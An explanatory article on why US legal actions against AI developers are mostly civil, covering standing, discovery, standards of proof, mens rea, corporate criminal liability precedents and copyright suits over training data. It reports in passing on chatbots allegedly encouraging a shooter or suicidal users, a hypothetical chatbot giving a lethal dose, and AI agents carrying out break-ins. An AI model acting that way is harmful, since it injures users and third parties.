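# Why lawsuits against AI developers are mostly civil, and when a government prosecutor would step in

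## How a lawsuit, a regulator's action and a prosecution differ

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can face civil or criminal cases in the United States. In a civil case, a person, company or public body asks a court for money or an order, and the case cannot end in a conviction. In a criminal case, or prosecution, the government tries to convict a person or company of a crime. Almost every legal action against an AI developer so far has been civil. Authors and publishers have sued over the text used to train the models, and families have sued over deaths. Regulators and state attorneys general (the states' chief lawyers) have gone to court over privacy and promises of safety.

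The consulting firm J.S. Held keeps a count of AI cases that covers developers as well as companies and public bodies that use AI. Carolino (2026) reported in *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment* that the count had reached 468 disputes by the end of September 2026, 115 of them begun that year. Copyright is the largest group. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) listed 138 copyright suits against AI companies in late August. The other groups in J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) are product liability, consumer protection, biometric privacy and challenges to state AI laws. All of these are civil, and the firm gives no figure for prosecutions.

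In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) sorted 559 US federal court opinions that involved AI, from 2006 to April 2026. In 217 of them, AI came up only because it was used in the litigation itself, typically because someone had filed AI-written papers. A government body was the plaintiff in 21 of the other 342, or about 6%. Yu and Hutson group criminal charges with negligence and other injury claims in a "harmful conduct" category of 38 opinions, and every case they describe from that category is civil. Opinions are only a rough guide to the cases brought, because a case that ends early, in a settlement or a guilty plea, often leaves no written opinion.

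The defendant in a criminal case in an AI database may not be an AI company. *DAIL*, a database from George Washington University's Ethical Tech Initiative, includes disputes over algorithms that help judges decide sentences. In one such dispute, *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant was a man whom a Wisconsin court had sentenced with the help of a risk score, and nobody had accused the software's maker of anything.

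Private plaintiffs and public enforcers often pursue the same company at the same time. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) goes through each of the 13 complaints filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. All 13 were civil, but an attorney general's case follows somewhat different rules from a private plaintiff's, so this section distinguishes private lawsuits, civil actions by government and criminal prosecutions.

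| | Civil suit by a private party | Civil enforcement | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | Anyone with a legal injury of their own | A regulator or attorney general with power under a statute | A government prosecutor |
| What it needs to begin | A complaint whose facts make the claim plausible | Suspicion to investigate; a complaint or an agency's own charges to open a case | Suspicion to investigate; probable cause to charge |
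| How evidence comes in | Discovery, mostly after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss | Binding demands for documents before any case, then discovery | Subpoenas, search warrants, witnesses who cooperate |
| Standard of proof | Preponderance of the evidence: more likely than not | Usually the same | Beyond a reasonable doubt, for every element of the crime |
| State of mind | Often none, or ordinary carelessness | Often none; knowledge can raise the penalty | Usually knowledge or purpose; for some crimes recklessness or criminal negligence |
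| What the winner gets | Damages or a court order | Penalties, refunds, an order to change conduct | A conviction, with prison for people and fines or probation for companies |

### A civil suit, from complaint to settlement

A plaintiff first needs standing, which is the right to bring the dispute to court. In federal court the plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could repair. A risk of injury alone is not enough for damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people in its files as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court allowed people whose files had been sent to a business to recover damages, but not the more than 6,000 others, because nobody outside the bureau had seen the error in their files. Similarly, when an AI model nearly causes a disaster,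 no one has a claim for damages, and Yu and Hutson give this as one reason why near-misses rarely appear in court opinions.

State courts set their own tests for who can sue. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, after a series of break-ins by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property themselves. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it spent staff time countering the practice it complains of. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under this law, only an order or the return of what the defendant took from them.

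The complaint must then contain facts that make the claim plausible, not just bare accusations. The Supreme Court set that standard for federal courts in decisions from 2007 and 2009. The standard is low compared with proof, but the plaintiff has to meet it before seeing any of the company's files.

Most companies respond with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, and the company argues that the plaintiff still has no legal claim. OpenAI has filed one in a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Other defendants cite an arbitration clause in their terms of service, which sends the dispute to a private arbitrator,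 or Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what other people post. Yu and Hutson found that arguments like these often ended AI cases before any judge examined what the system did.

A plaintiff can often amend an inadequate complaint and refile it, which is one reason these cases take so long. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and filed its third amended complaint on 21 August 2026, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

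If the court does not dismiss the complaint, discovery begins. Each side can demand documents and data from the other and question witnesses under oath, within limits of relevance and cost. For an outsider, this is the main attraction of a civil suit, because the evidence is usually on the developer's servers. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Edelson (2026), a law firm that represents plaintiffs, describes the order as significant.

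Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a "Catch-22" in discovery, where a party cannot justify a request for access to a model without facts about the model, and cannot get those facts without access. They looked at 24 proceedings in which someone wanted the source code of TrueAllele, a program that matches DNA samples, and in 21 of them the court refused to compel disclosure. That ratio probably overstates the difficulty of suing an AI developer, because the leading TrueAllele disputes arose in criminal cases, where the accused wanted code belonging to an outside vendor, and the rules of civil discovery between two parties to a suit are more generous. Cen and colleagues also found that once a court did force disclosure and a system's flaws became plain, a settlement often followed.

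Few suits reach trial. In those that do, the plaintiff must persuade the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. Much more often the parties settle, usually in private, which pays the plaintiffs but leaves the legal questions open for later cases. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* mentions a leading wrongful death case against a generative AI company that ended with a settlement in principle on undisclosed terms. As of May 2026, no suit of this kind over a chatbot had produced a judgment against the company, according to *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (AFP, in The Star, 2026).

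### A prosecution, from first inquiry to verdict

A criminal case starts with an investigation, which can run for years and end without charges. Prosecutors need no proof to open one, and they can send a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. A federal grand jury can issue a subpoena without first showing that anyone has probably committed a crime. To get a search warrant, however, an investigator must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime in a particular place, such as an office or an email account. Probable cause means a fair probability based on the known facts. It is a lower standard than proof by a preponderance, so it can exist even when innocence is the more likely explanation.

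The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets employees refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them, but companies have no such right. An engineer can therefore stay silent while the employer has to hand over the engineer's work emails. The jury in a civil suit may hold a witness's silence against that witness, but a criminal jury may not do the same to a defendant.

To charge a serious federal crime, the prosecutor normally takes the evidence to a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, who meet in secret and hear no defence. If at least 12 of them find probable cause, they issue an indictment, the formal charge. In many states a prosecutor can file the charge directly. Under Justice Department policy, which is stricter than the Constitution, federal prosecutors should bring charges only if they believe the admissible evidence will probably be enough for a conviction.

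Most defendants who face federal charges plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence or fewer charges. A company can be charged with crimes that its employees commit in their jobs, but it may get a deferred prosecution agreement instead of pleading guilty. Under such an agreement, the prosecutor files charges and later drops them if the company pays and reforms. If a case goes to trial, all the jurors must agree that the prosecutor has proved every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Unlike a plaintiff who loses a civil trial, the government cannot appeal an acquittal.

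Headlines tend to blur the difference between an investigation, a charge and a conviction. When Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, he had charged nobody, though The Star reported that he left open the possibility of charges. Prosecutors subpoena a company to get its documents. A grand jury can indict after hearing one side if it finds probable cause, but only a plea or a verdict establishes guilt.

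### Why a victim cannot order a prosecution, and where regulators come in

A family that holds an AI company responsible for a death can sue it whether or not any official agrees with them. They can also report the company to the police, but they cannot force a prosecution. A US prosecutor may decline the case, and courts very rarely reverse that decision.

The leading case on whether a private citizen can compel a prosecution is *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973). A Texas mother asked the federal courts to stop a district attorney from refusing to prosecute fathers who failed to support children born outside marriage, including the father of her own child. The Supreme Court held that she had no standing, because a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes somebody else. The law treats a crime as a wrong against the public, so the decision to prosecute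 belongs to the executive branch. Prosecutors also have many more possible cases than staff, and a judge who sees only one case is poorly placed to rank it against the rest. The Crime Victims' Rights Act of 2004 gives victims of federal crimes the right to confer with the prosecutor, speak at sentencing and receive restitution, but it expressly preserves the prosecutor's discretion.

Some other countries give victims a greater role in starting criminal cases. In England and Wales a private person can start a prosecution, although the Director of Public Prosecutions may take it over and stop it. In France a victim can, under certain conditions, bring in an investigating judge after the prosecutor has declined to act.

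The American rule, under which each side usually pays its own lawyers whoever wins, largely explains why most cases are civil. A person who sues needs an injury and a lawyer, and injury lawyers commonly work for a share of the money recovered, so a family without money can still sue a rich company. A prosecution depends on a public office willing to spend its budget on an untested legal theory against a defendant with very good lawyers.

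Regulators fall between prosecutors and private plaintiffs. Like prosecutors, they act for the public, need no injury of their own, and can demand documents before filing a case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, demands them through a civil investigative demand. But regulators' cases end as civil suits do, with a money penalty, refunds or an order. Neither the FTC nor the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock markets, can charge anybody with a crime. Either can pass its evidence to the Justice Department, which decides for itself whether to prosecute. Some state attorneys general, however, can prosecute certain crimes as well as sue.

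The federal AI cases that Yu and Hutson attribute to the SEC and FTC are mostly about false advertising in a broad sense. The SEC has sued over misstatements to investors about what a company's AI could do, and the FTC has sued a business that made unfounded claims about using AI to pick profitable products for online shops. Similarly, the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly allege, as Bernard and Hendrix summarise it, that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Such an allegation does not require proof that the product caused any particular death, which is often the hardest thing for a family to prove.

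Public enforcers can also act on a danger that has injured few people or none, whereas a private plaintiff in federal court must first show who was hurt. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by testing dangerous models without proper supervision, according to Telecompaper's *California sues OpenAI over dangerous AI models*.

### What the defendant must have known or wanted

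Nearly every serious crime has two parts, a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. Lawyers call the second part mens rea. Many US states take their definitions from the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers, published in 1962. It has four levels, and each is easier to see in an invented case:

- Purpose: the defendant wants the result. An engineer builds a voice-cloning tool so that a gang of fraudsters can empty pensioners' bank accounts.
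- Knowledge: the defendant is practically certain of the result without necessarily wanting it. A manager keeps a medical chatbot on sale after learning that it gives a lethal dose almost every time someone asks about a common heart drug.
- Recklessness: the defendant knows of a serious and unjustified risk and disregards it. A product chief reads a test report that the chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users, and launches it unchanged to meet a deadline.
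- Criminal negligence: the defendant does not notice a serious risk that any reasonable person would have noticed, and the lapse is gross. A firm sells a chatbot for dosing advice to parents, and it never occurs to anyone there to check the doses.

Ordinary negligence, the usual basis for civil injury suits, is less serious than the last of these. The family only has to show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. In some product liability claims, a defect in the product is enough, even if the company took reasonable care.

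Copyright and export crimes require willfulness, meaning that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. A salesman acts willfully if he ships restricted AI chips to a forbidden buyer after his firm's lawyer has told him he needs a licence. If he honestly believes he doesn't need one, he isn't acting willfully, although his employer may still owe a civil penalty. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that for most other crimes, defendants need only have known the facts that made their conduct criminal, not the law.

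A developer is harder to prosecute when the user of its AI system commits the crime. Aiding and abetting means helping another person's crime with the intent that it succeed, and a developer who merely knows that some customers are criminals does not have that intent. Just Security identifies two obstacles for prosecutors. It is hard to show that a developer knew what a model would do, because models behave unpredictably. It is also hard to show that the developer meant to help the few people who misuse a model, because millions of others use the same model lawfully. The first obstacle seems likely to shrink, since a developer that tests its models thoroughly and records the results will find it harder to claim surprise when a model does what the tests had shown it could do.

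The legal experts AFP consulted about the Florida investigation thought recklessness and negligence were the most plausible charges. The Star adds that these are often misdemeanours, the less serious class of crime.

### One death, three routes

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose chatbot. A man asks it how much of two medicines he can safely take together, it gives a dangerous dose, and he follows the advice and dies. The company accepts that the answer was wrong and caused his death. The dispute is about whether the managers knew of the risk. A safety tester had emailed them a warning about this failure, but they testify that they never opened the message, and the surviving records are inconclusive. After hearing all the evidence, a fair-minded person would put the chance that they knew at 70%.

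The man's family sues. They may not need to prove knowledge, since for negligence it is enough that the managers should have known. If one of their claims does require knowledge, the family has proved it, because a civil claim needs only more than 50% and they have 70%. They recover damages for the death. They may still not get punitive damages, the extra sum that punishes a defendant for especially bad conduct. In California those require "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the usual civil one and the criminal one, and 70% might well not reach it.

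The state attorney general also sues, because the company had advertised the chatbot as safe for health questions. The advertisement was false regardless of what the managers knew, so a court can order the company to withdraw it and pay refunds. If the statute sets a higher penalty for knowing violations, a 70% likelihood that the managers knew will usually be enough for that too. The penalty goes to the state, and the family may receive none of it.

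A prosecutor with the same file considers a charge of reckless manslaughter, which requires proof that the managers knew of the risk. The evidence easily amounts to probable cause, so a grand jury could properly indict. At trial, however, the jury should acquit, because there is a 30% chance that the managers never knew, which is a reasonable doubt in the ordinary sense of the term. Angry jurors might convict anyway, but a judge must set the verdict aside if no rational juror could have found the proof sufficient. A federal prosecutor who followed the Justice Department's policy would not have brought the charge.

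The same facts can count as proved in a civil case and unproved in a criminal one because a wrong verdict against the defendant is considered worse in a criminal case. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant is liable or guilty, and suppose that a wrong verdict against the defendant is *k* times as bad as a wrong verdict in the defendant's favour. Finding against the defendant has an expected harm of *k* × (1 − *p*), and finding for the defendant has an expected harm of *p*. The first is smaller only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). In a dispute over money, the two mistakes are about equally bad, so *k* is 1 and the threshold is one half. For crimes, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If *k* is 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

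Courts decline to put a number on reasonable doubt, so 91% is only an illustration. But no plausible value of *k* for a crime lowers the threshold to 70%. If courts convicted in a hundred cases with evidence of this strength, they would punish about thirty defendants who had not known of the risk. Awarding damages in all hundred cases would also be wrong about thirty times, but refusing damages would be wrong about seventy times.

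The prosecutor's one other option is to charge criminal negligence, if the state has such an offence for deaths of this kind. Whether the managers opened the email would then not matter. The prosecutor would have to prove, again beyond a reasonable doubt, that missing the danger was a gross departure from reasonable care. A company whose own safety tester found the fault can at least point to that in its defence.

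Better evidence that the managers knew of the risk would change the result on the recklessness charge. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that a more clear-cut case would probably involve internal documents in which the company recognised the risks and perhaps did not take them seriously enough. *People v. Knoller*, a California case about dogs, illustrates how much evidence prosecutors may have when they win on a theory like this. Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their building. Just Security recounts that there had been about 30 earlier incidents, several people had warned her, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to control the animals. A jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter and second-degree murder, though the murder count went through years of further argument over what she had to be aware of.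 The prosecutor in the chatbot case has one email that the managers say they never opened. A reply from one of them telling the tester that the launch would go ahead anyway could be stronger evidence than everything else in the file.

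## When companies and toolmakers were prosecuted before generative AI, 1909 to 2023

In the example of the chatbot and the two medicines, the criminal charge depended on what a few managers knew. A prosecutor may want to charge the company as well, but a company cannot itself know or intend anything. The US Supreme Court resolved this problem in 1909, in a case about the price of shipping sugar.

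### How a company comes to have a guilty mind

The Elkins Act of 1903 made it a crime for a railroad to carry goods for less than its published rate. For most of 1904, the New York Central's published rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed by letter to carry sugar for one Detroit dealer at 18 cents, because the dealer could otherwise have had it sent by water. The shippers paid the full rate, and the railroad later refunded the difference. A jury convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, on six counts, and the court fined Pomeroy $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

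The railroad appealed, arguing that a fine on the company punished its stockholders, who were innocent and had no chance to be heard. It said that neither they nor the board had authorised the refunds, and that they could not lawfully have authorised a crime. The railroad had some support from Blackstone, who had written that a corporation cannot commit a crime, though its members can, and that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

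The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the appeal in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The justices started from a rule of civil law called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", which already made companies pay for wrongs that their employees committed in the course of their work, even against orders. The justices said they were going "only a step farther" by applying the same principle to crime. Pomeroy's job was to set freight rates, he knew about the rebates and intended them, and the railroad kept the business as a result. His knowledge and intent therefore counted as the railroad's. The justices also argued that the government could not stop the rebates while the law punished only individuals, because the companies went on profiting from them. They accepted that there are some crimes a company cannot commit, but did not list them.

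Federal prosecutors still rely on this rule. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, the part of its manual that deals with companies, requires them to show that an employee or other agent committed the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Courts interpret both conditions broadly. In 1985 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Automated Medical Laboratories for what an employee of a subsidiary had done. The company argued that he had acted out of personal ambition, but the judges reasoned that his promotion depended on the company doing well. A company can be guilty even if it made no money from the crime, and even if it had a policy against the conduct that managers honestly tried to enforce.

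The rule is broad, but it requires a human being whose state of mind the court can attribute to the company. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury add together what several bank employees separately knew, but other courts have been wary of doing this, and the knowledge still came from people. This requirement could matter when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if an employee did it. A Just Security article predicts that companies will increasingly face criminal liability for their AI agents, with courts asking whether the agent acted within the scope of its "employment" and for the company's benefit. The 1909 decision gives this prediction only limited support, because it rests on what Pomeroy knew and intended. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if an engineer had known what the agent was going to do and let it run.

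In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false information its website chatbot gave about bereavement fares. The claim was a civil one for negligent misrepresentation, which does not require proof that anyone knew the information was false.

Canadian law is narrower than American law about whose conduct can make a company guilty of a crime. CIPPIC's *When AI Kills*, a guide from a Canadian technology law clinic, explains that since 2004 prosecutors have had to show fault by a senior officer. For most crimes, the officer must have taken part, directed others or failed to stop them. For crimes of negligence, the officer's conduct must have been a marked departure from the proper standard of care. Under these rules, the mining company Detour Gold pleaded guilty to criminal negligence after a worker died from exposure to sodium cyanide. In the United States, a crime by a fairly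 junior employee can be enough to convict the company, and food and drug law allows the conviction of executives who did nothing actively wrong but had the power to prevent a violation.

### Deaths caused by a product

On 10 August 1978 a van hit the back of a Ford Pinto in Elkhart County, Indiana. The Pinto burst into flames, and the three teenage girls in it died. The county prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, believed that Ford's executives had known the fuel tank was dangerous and had left it unchanged to save money. A month later a grand jury indicted Ford on three counts of reckless homicide.

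Prosecutors had blamed a company for deaths before this case. In 1908 the government's lawyers in the New York Central case cited a homicide prosecution over a ship with too few life preservers. But large manufacturers rarely faced such charges, and this trial became famous. It lasted ten weeks in the small town of Winamac, 50 miles from the crash.

Ford could point to other causes. According to Becker, Jipson and Bruce, in *The Pinto Legacy*, the van's driver had reached down for a dropped cigarette and looked up too late to stop. The road had high kerbs and no shoulder to pull onto. The prosecution put the difference in speed between the vehicles at 15 to 35 miles per hour, while Ford put it above 50. One of Ford's witnesses testified that no small car of the time could have survived such a crash without leaking fuel.

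The jury saw only part of Cosentino's case. The judge limited the question of recklessness to 41 days in which Ford had allegedly been too slow to recall the car, according to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017). He also refused to admit documents that Cosentino considered crucial, after conceding in open court that he had probably let in too much already, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*. On 13 March 1980 the jury acquitted Ford on all three counts. Some jurors said afterwards that they did not think the Pinto was safe, but that the prosecutor had not given them enough evidence to convict. The foreman said a few of them felt "a little shortchanged" by how little the judge had let them see.

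Two years earlier, a civil jury in California had ruled against Ford in a suit by a boy badly burned in another Pinto. It awarded $127.8 million, of which $125 million was punitive damages, according to *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later* (2025). The trial judge later cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. Even so, the civil suit cost Ford far more than the criminal case could have, because the maximum fine in Indiana was $30,000. Cosentino had a budget of about $20,000 to prosecute one of the largest companies in the world, according to WRTV's *1980* (2020).

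Becker, Jipson and Bruce (2002), in *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited*, interviewed 22 people, most of whom had been directly involved in the case, and concluded that the prosecution had influenced the law of corporate liability despite the acquittal. The case showed that a prosecutor could bring a manufacturer before a jury for ignoring a known danger, but also that it was hard to convict one.

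Uber was never charged after one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car struck her as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the car's automatic braking had been disabled to make its behaviour less erratic, as Fortune (2019) reported, and that Uber relied on a backup driver to intervene. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on a phone until about the time of the crash. Police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal (2019).

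The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had worked with Uber, so it passed the decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe* reports that in March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability" by Uber. She recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

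Helen Stamp, a researcher cited by CIPPIC, argues that Uber was reckless in how it tested its cars on public roads and that senior managers tolerated this. Vasquez's plea meant that no court would examine the argument. CIPPIC sees the case as part of a general American reluctance to prosecute companies, for fear of holding back innovation. That may be part of the explanation, but CIPPIC offers no evidence that Polk thought this way. A simpler explanation is that Uber had given Vasquez the job of watching the road, and she was not watching it. If a car with nobody on board kills someone in similar circumstances, prosecutors will have no such person to charge.

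### Tools and services that criminals use

Ford and Uber faced blame for what their own products did. Many of the worst uses of AI also involve a criminal user, and the developer's guilt then depends on its connection to that user's crime. The connection is clear when the same person writes and releases a program, as the graduate student Robert Morris did with the internet worm that led to his 1990 conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law. It is much less clear when a company sells a service to millions of people, some of whom are criminals. The federal prosecutions of the people behind the classified advertising site Backpage and of the delivery company FedEx show how much a prosecutor needs beyond proof that a defendant knew about customers' crimes.

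In 2018 the Justice Department seized Backpage and indicted seven people involved in creating and running it. Some of the charges were under the Travel Act, which required proof that the defendants intended to promote or facilitate prostitution. That is close to the intent needed for aiding and abetting, although the defendants were accused of committing the offence themselves. According to the indictment, as Just Security summarises it, Backpage's staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before publishing them, coached advertisers on how to reword the rest, and capped the number of reports they sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children. After Craigslist, a competitor, closed its adult section, Backpage allegedly pursued that business and used contractors abroad to create and promote advertisements.

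The chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and the sales director, Dan Hyer, pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In November 2023 a jury convicted the co-founder Michael Lacey, the executive vice president Scott Spear and the chief financial officer John Brunst, and acquitted two lower-ranking employees of all charges. The jury convicted Lacey on only one count, for money laundering, and could not agree on most of the other charges against him.

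FedEx had done much better after a grand jury indicted it in 2014 for distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to do so. The charges concerned parcels it had delivered for online pharmacies that sold medicines to anyone who filled in a questionnaire. Prosecutors alleged that drug enforcement officials, the Food and Drug Administration and members of Congress had warned FedEx that such sales were illegal, and that it kept some of these customers even after learning that pharmacy owners had been arrested or convicted. Its rival UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million, but FedEx pleaded not guilty.

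The trial began in 2016 before Judge Charles Breyer, without a jury. Breyer doubted that the government could prove FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended them to be distributed illegally. He asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. Four days into the trial, the government dropped all the charges without giving a reason.

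Just Security attributes the different outcomes mainly to how each business treated its criminal customers. Backpage's staff gave them tailored help that only lawbreakers could use, such as advice on disguising advertisements for prostitution. FedEx carried the pharmacies' parcels the same way as everyone else's. The pharmacies were also a small part of FedEx's business, while prosecutors could argue that Backpage had designed its business around the crime.

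This is a sensible reading of the two cases, but no court has endorsed it as a test. Nobody outside the Justice Department knows exactly why it dropped the case against FedEx, and the agents' expected testimony might have been the only reason. The comparison still gives a rough idea of how the two cases might apply to AI companies. A developer that tunes a model to write phishing emails and advertises it on criminal forums resembles Backpage. One that sells a general-purpose chatbot, knowing that a few users will write phishing emails with it, is closer to FedEx.

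Backpage's staff had to decide to edit each advertisement, and those decisions were evidence of what they intended. A chatbot can give a criminal tailored help that is just as detailed without any employee knowing about it. There may be no human intent behind that help, so prosecutors would have to look for intent in how the company designed, marketed or supervised the system.

The Supreme Court took a similar view of general-purpose services in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), although that was a civil suit. The relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had aided and abetted the attack by letting the group use their platforms and recommending its content to users. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation"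 in the wrongdoing, and that the companies had only given the group the same service as everyone else. The companies were not liable just because they knew terrorists used their platforms and could have done more to remove them.

*Taamneh* interpreted a terrorism statute and did not decide what prosecutors must prove. Still, the justices drew on the general law of aiding and abetting, including criminal cases, and a criminal court is unlikely to require less of prosecutors than the justices required of plaintiffs suing for damages. The justices said a company might be liable if it provided an ordinary service in an unusual way, or if its goods were so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group would amount to helping with an attack. Whether an AI model could ever count as such goods is an open question.

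The Justice Department's stated policy is also fairly reassuring for toolmakers. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about cryptocurrency, but he added that the law is the same for every technology.

### How federal prosecutors decide whether to charge a company

Federal prosecutors do not have to charge a company whenever they have enough evidence to do so. The Department of Justice has no presumption for or against charging companies. Its prosecutors first ask what they would ask about a person: whether the evidence is sufficient, how likely they are to win at trial, what good a conviction would do, and whether something other than prosecution would be adequate. They then weigh 11 further factors that apply to companies, including how serious the offence was, how widespread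 the wrongdoing was, whether managers condoned it, and whether the company reported itself, cooperated and fixed the problem. This is internal guidance, so a company cannot enforce it in court.

One of the 11 factors is whether civil or regulatory action would be enough. The prosecutor considers what penalties a regulator could impose, how likely it is to impose an effective one, and how leaving the matter to the regulator would affect federal law enforcement. The more regulators and attorneys general do about AI companies, the easier it is for a prosecutor to conclude that nothing more is needed. However, civil alternatives are less suitable when the violation is serious, when it is part of a pattern, or when an earlier penalty did not lead the company to fix the problem. Another factor, the company's record of misconduct, includes civil and regulatory cases. A developer that pays a penalty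 over a dangerous product and then carries on as before therefore gives prosecutors a reason to step in.

Prosecutors may also consider how a conviction would harm innocent employees, shareholders and pension holders. The New York Central lost in 1909 with essentially the same argument about its stockholders. Such harm did not protect the railroad from conviction, but today it can help persuade a prosecutor not to seek one. For a company that sells to the government, a conviction can be worse than the fine, because agencies may bar it from future contracts.

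When a conviction would do too much harm and dropping the case would let the company off too lightly, the Department can offer a deferred prosecution agreement. The company pays, reforms and usually agrees to a statement of what it did. Sometimes it must also accept an outside monitor. If the company seriously breaches the terms, the prosecution can go ahead, and the statement makes its defence much harder. The Department generally disfavours giving the same company a second agreement for similar misconduct.

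General Motors received a deferred prosecution agreement over faulty ignition switches, which could cut the engine while the car was moving and disable the airbags. By May 2015, the administrator of the company's compensation fund had acknowledged 104 deaths. Steinzor (2015), in *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"*, argued that carmakers had come to see billions of dollars in civil penalties and damages as a routine cost of business, and that only prosecuting individual executives would change the companies' behavior. A few months later, federal prosecutors charged GM with fraud and with concealing the defect from its regulator, but they charged no executives. GM paid $900 million under the agreement, and a court dismissed the charges in 2018.

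That outcome conflicts with the Department's principles, under which prosecutors should focus on individuals from the start of an investigation and should almost never let a deal with the company protect its employees from charges. But it can be hard to find one person in a large company who both knew enough and had enough authority to be guilty of a serious crime. A family or a regulator can often win without identifying such a person.

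### How often companies are convicted

Federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, compared with 66,662 individuals, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report*. The number of organisations was up from 80 the year before, but the Commission's *Number of Sentenced Organizations Over Time* shows no lasting increase. In the ten years from 2016, it never exceeded the 132 recorded in 2016.

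Most of the 110 sentenced organizations were much smaller than the leading AI companies. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* reports that 66% had fewer than 50 employees and only 7% were publicly traded. Of the 110, 92% had pleaded guilty. The median fine was $500,000, but a few very large fines raised the average to about $38 million. In 62% of the cases, prosecutors had also charged at least one related individual.

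These figures understate how often federal prosecutors take action against large companies, because they leave out deferred prosecution agreements and similar deals. They also exclude convictions in state courts, where a case like the one against Ford would be brought. Environmental crimes made up 37% of the total and fraud 23%. Only one organisation was sentenced for infringing copyright or trademarks, although copyright is the most common subject of civil suits against AI companies.

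## Rights holders sue over training data, 2022 to 2026

Copyright infringement can be a crime, but copyright owners can sue without a prosecutor, and many have done so over AI training. Programmers filed the first suit over generative AI in November 2022, against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. It concerned Copilot, a coding assistant trained on code the programmers had published. Artists and the picture agency Getty Images sued the makers of image generators in early 2023, and novelists, newspapers and record companies followed. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reported eight new suits that month, on top of the 138 counted by late August.

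### Why copyright owners can manage without a prosecutor

A copyright belongs to a particular person or company, so if somebody copies a work without permission, it is clear who can sue. The owner has to prove ownership and copying, but not what the defendant knew or intended. A publisher that reprints a novel infringes even if it honestly believes the copyright has expired. AI developers can rarely deny copying, because training a model starts with copying the training data, so they argue that the copying was fair use.

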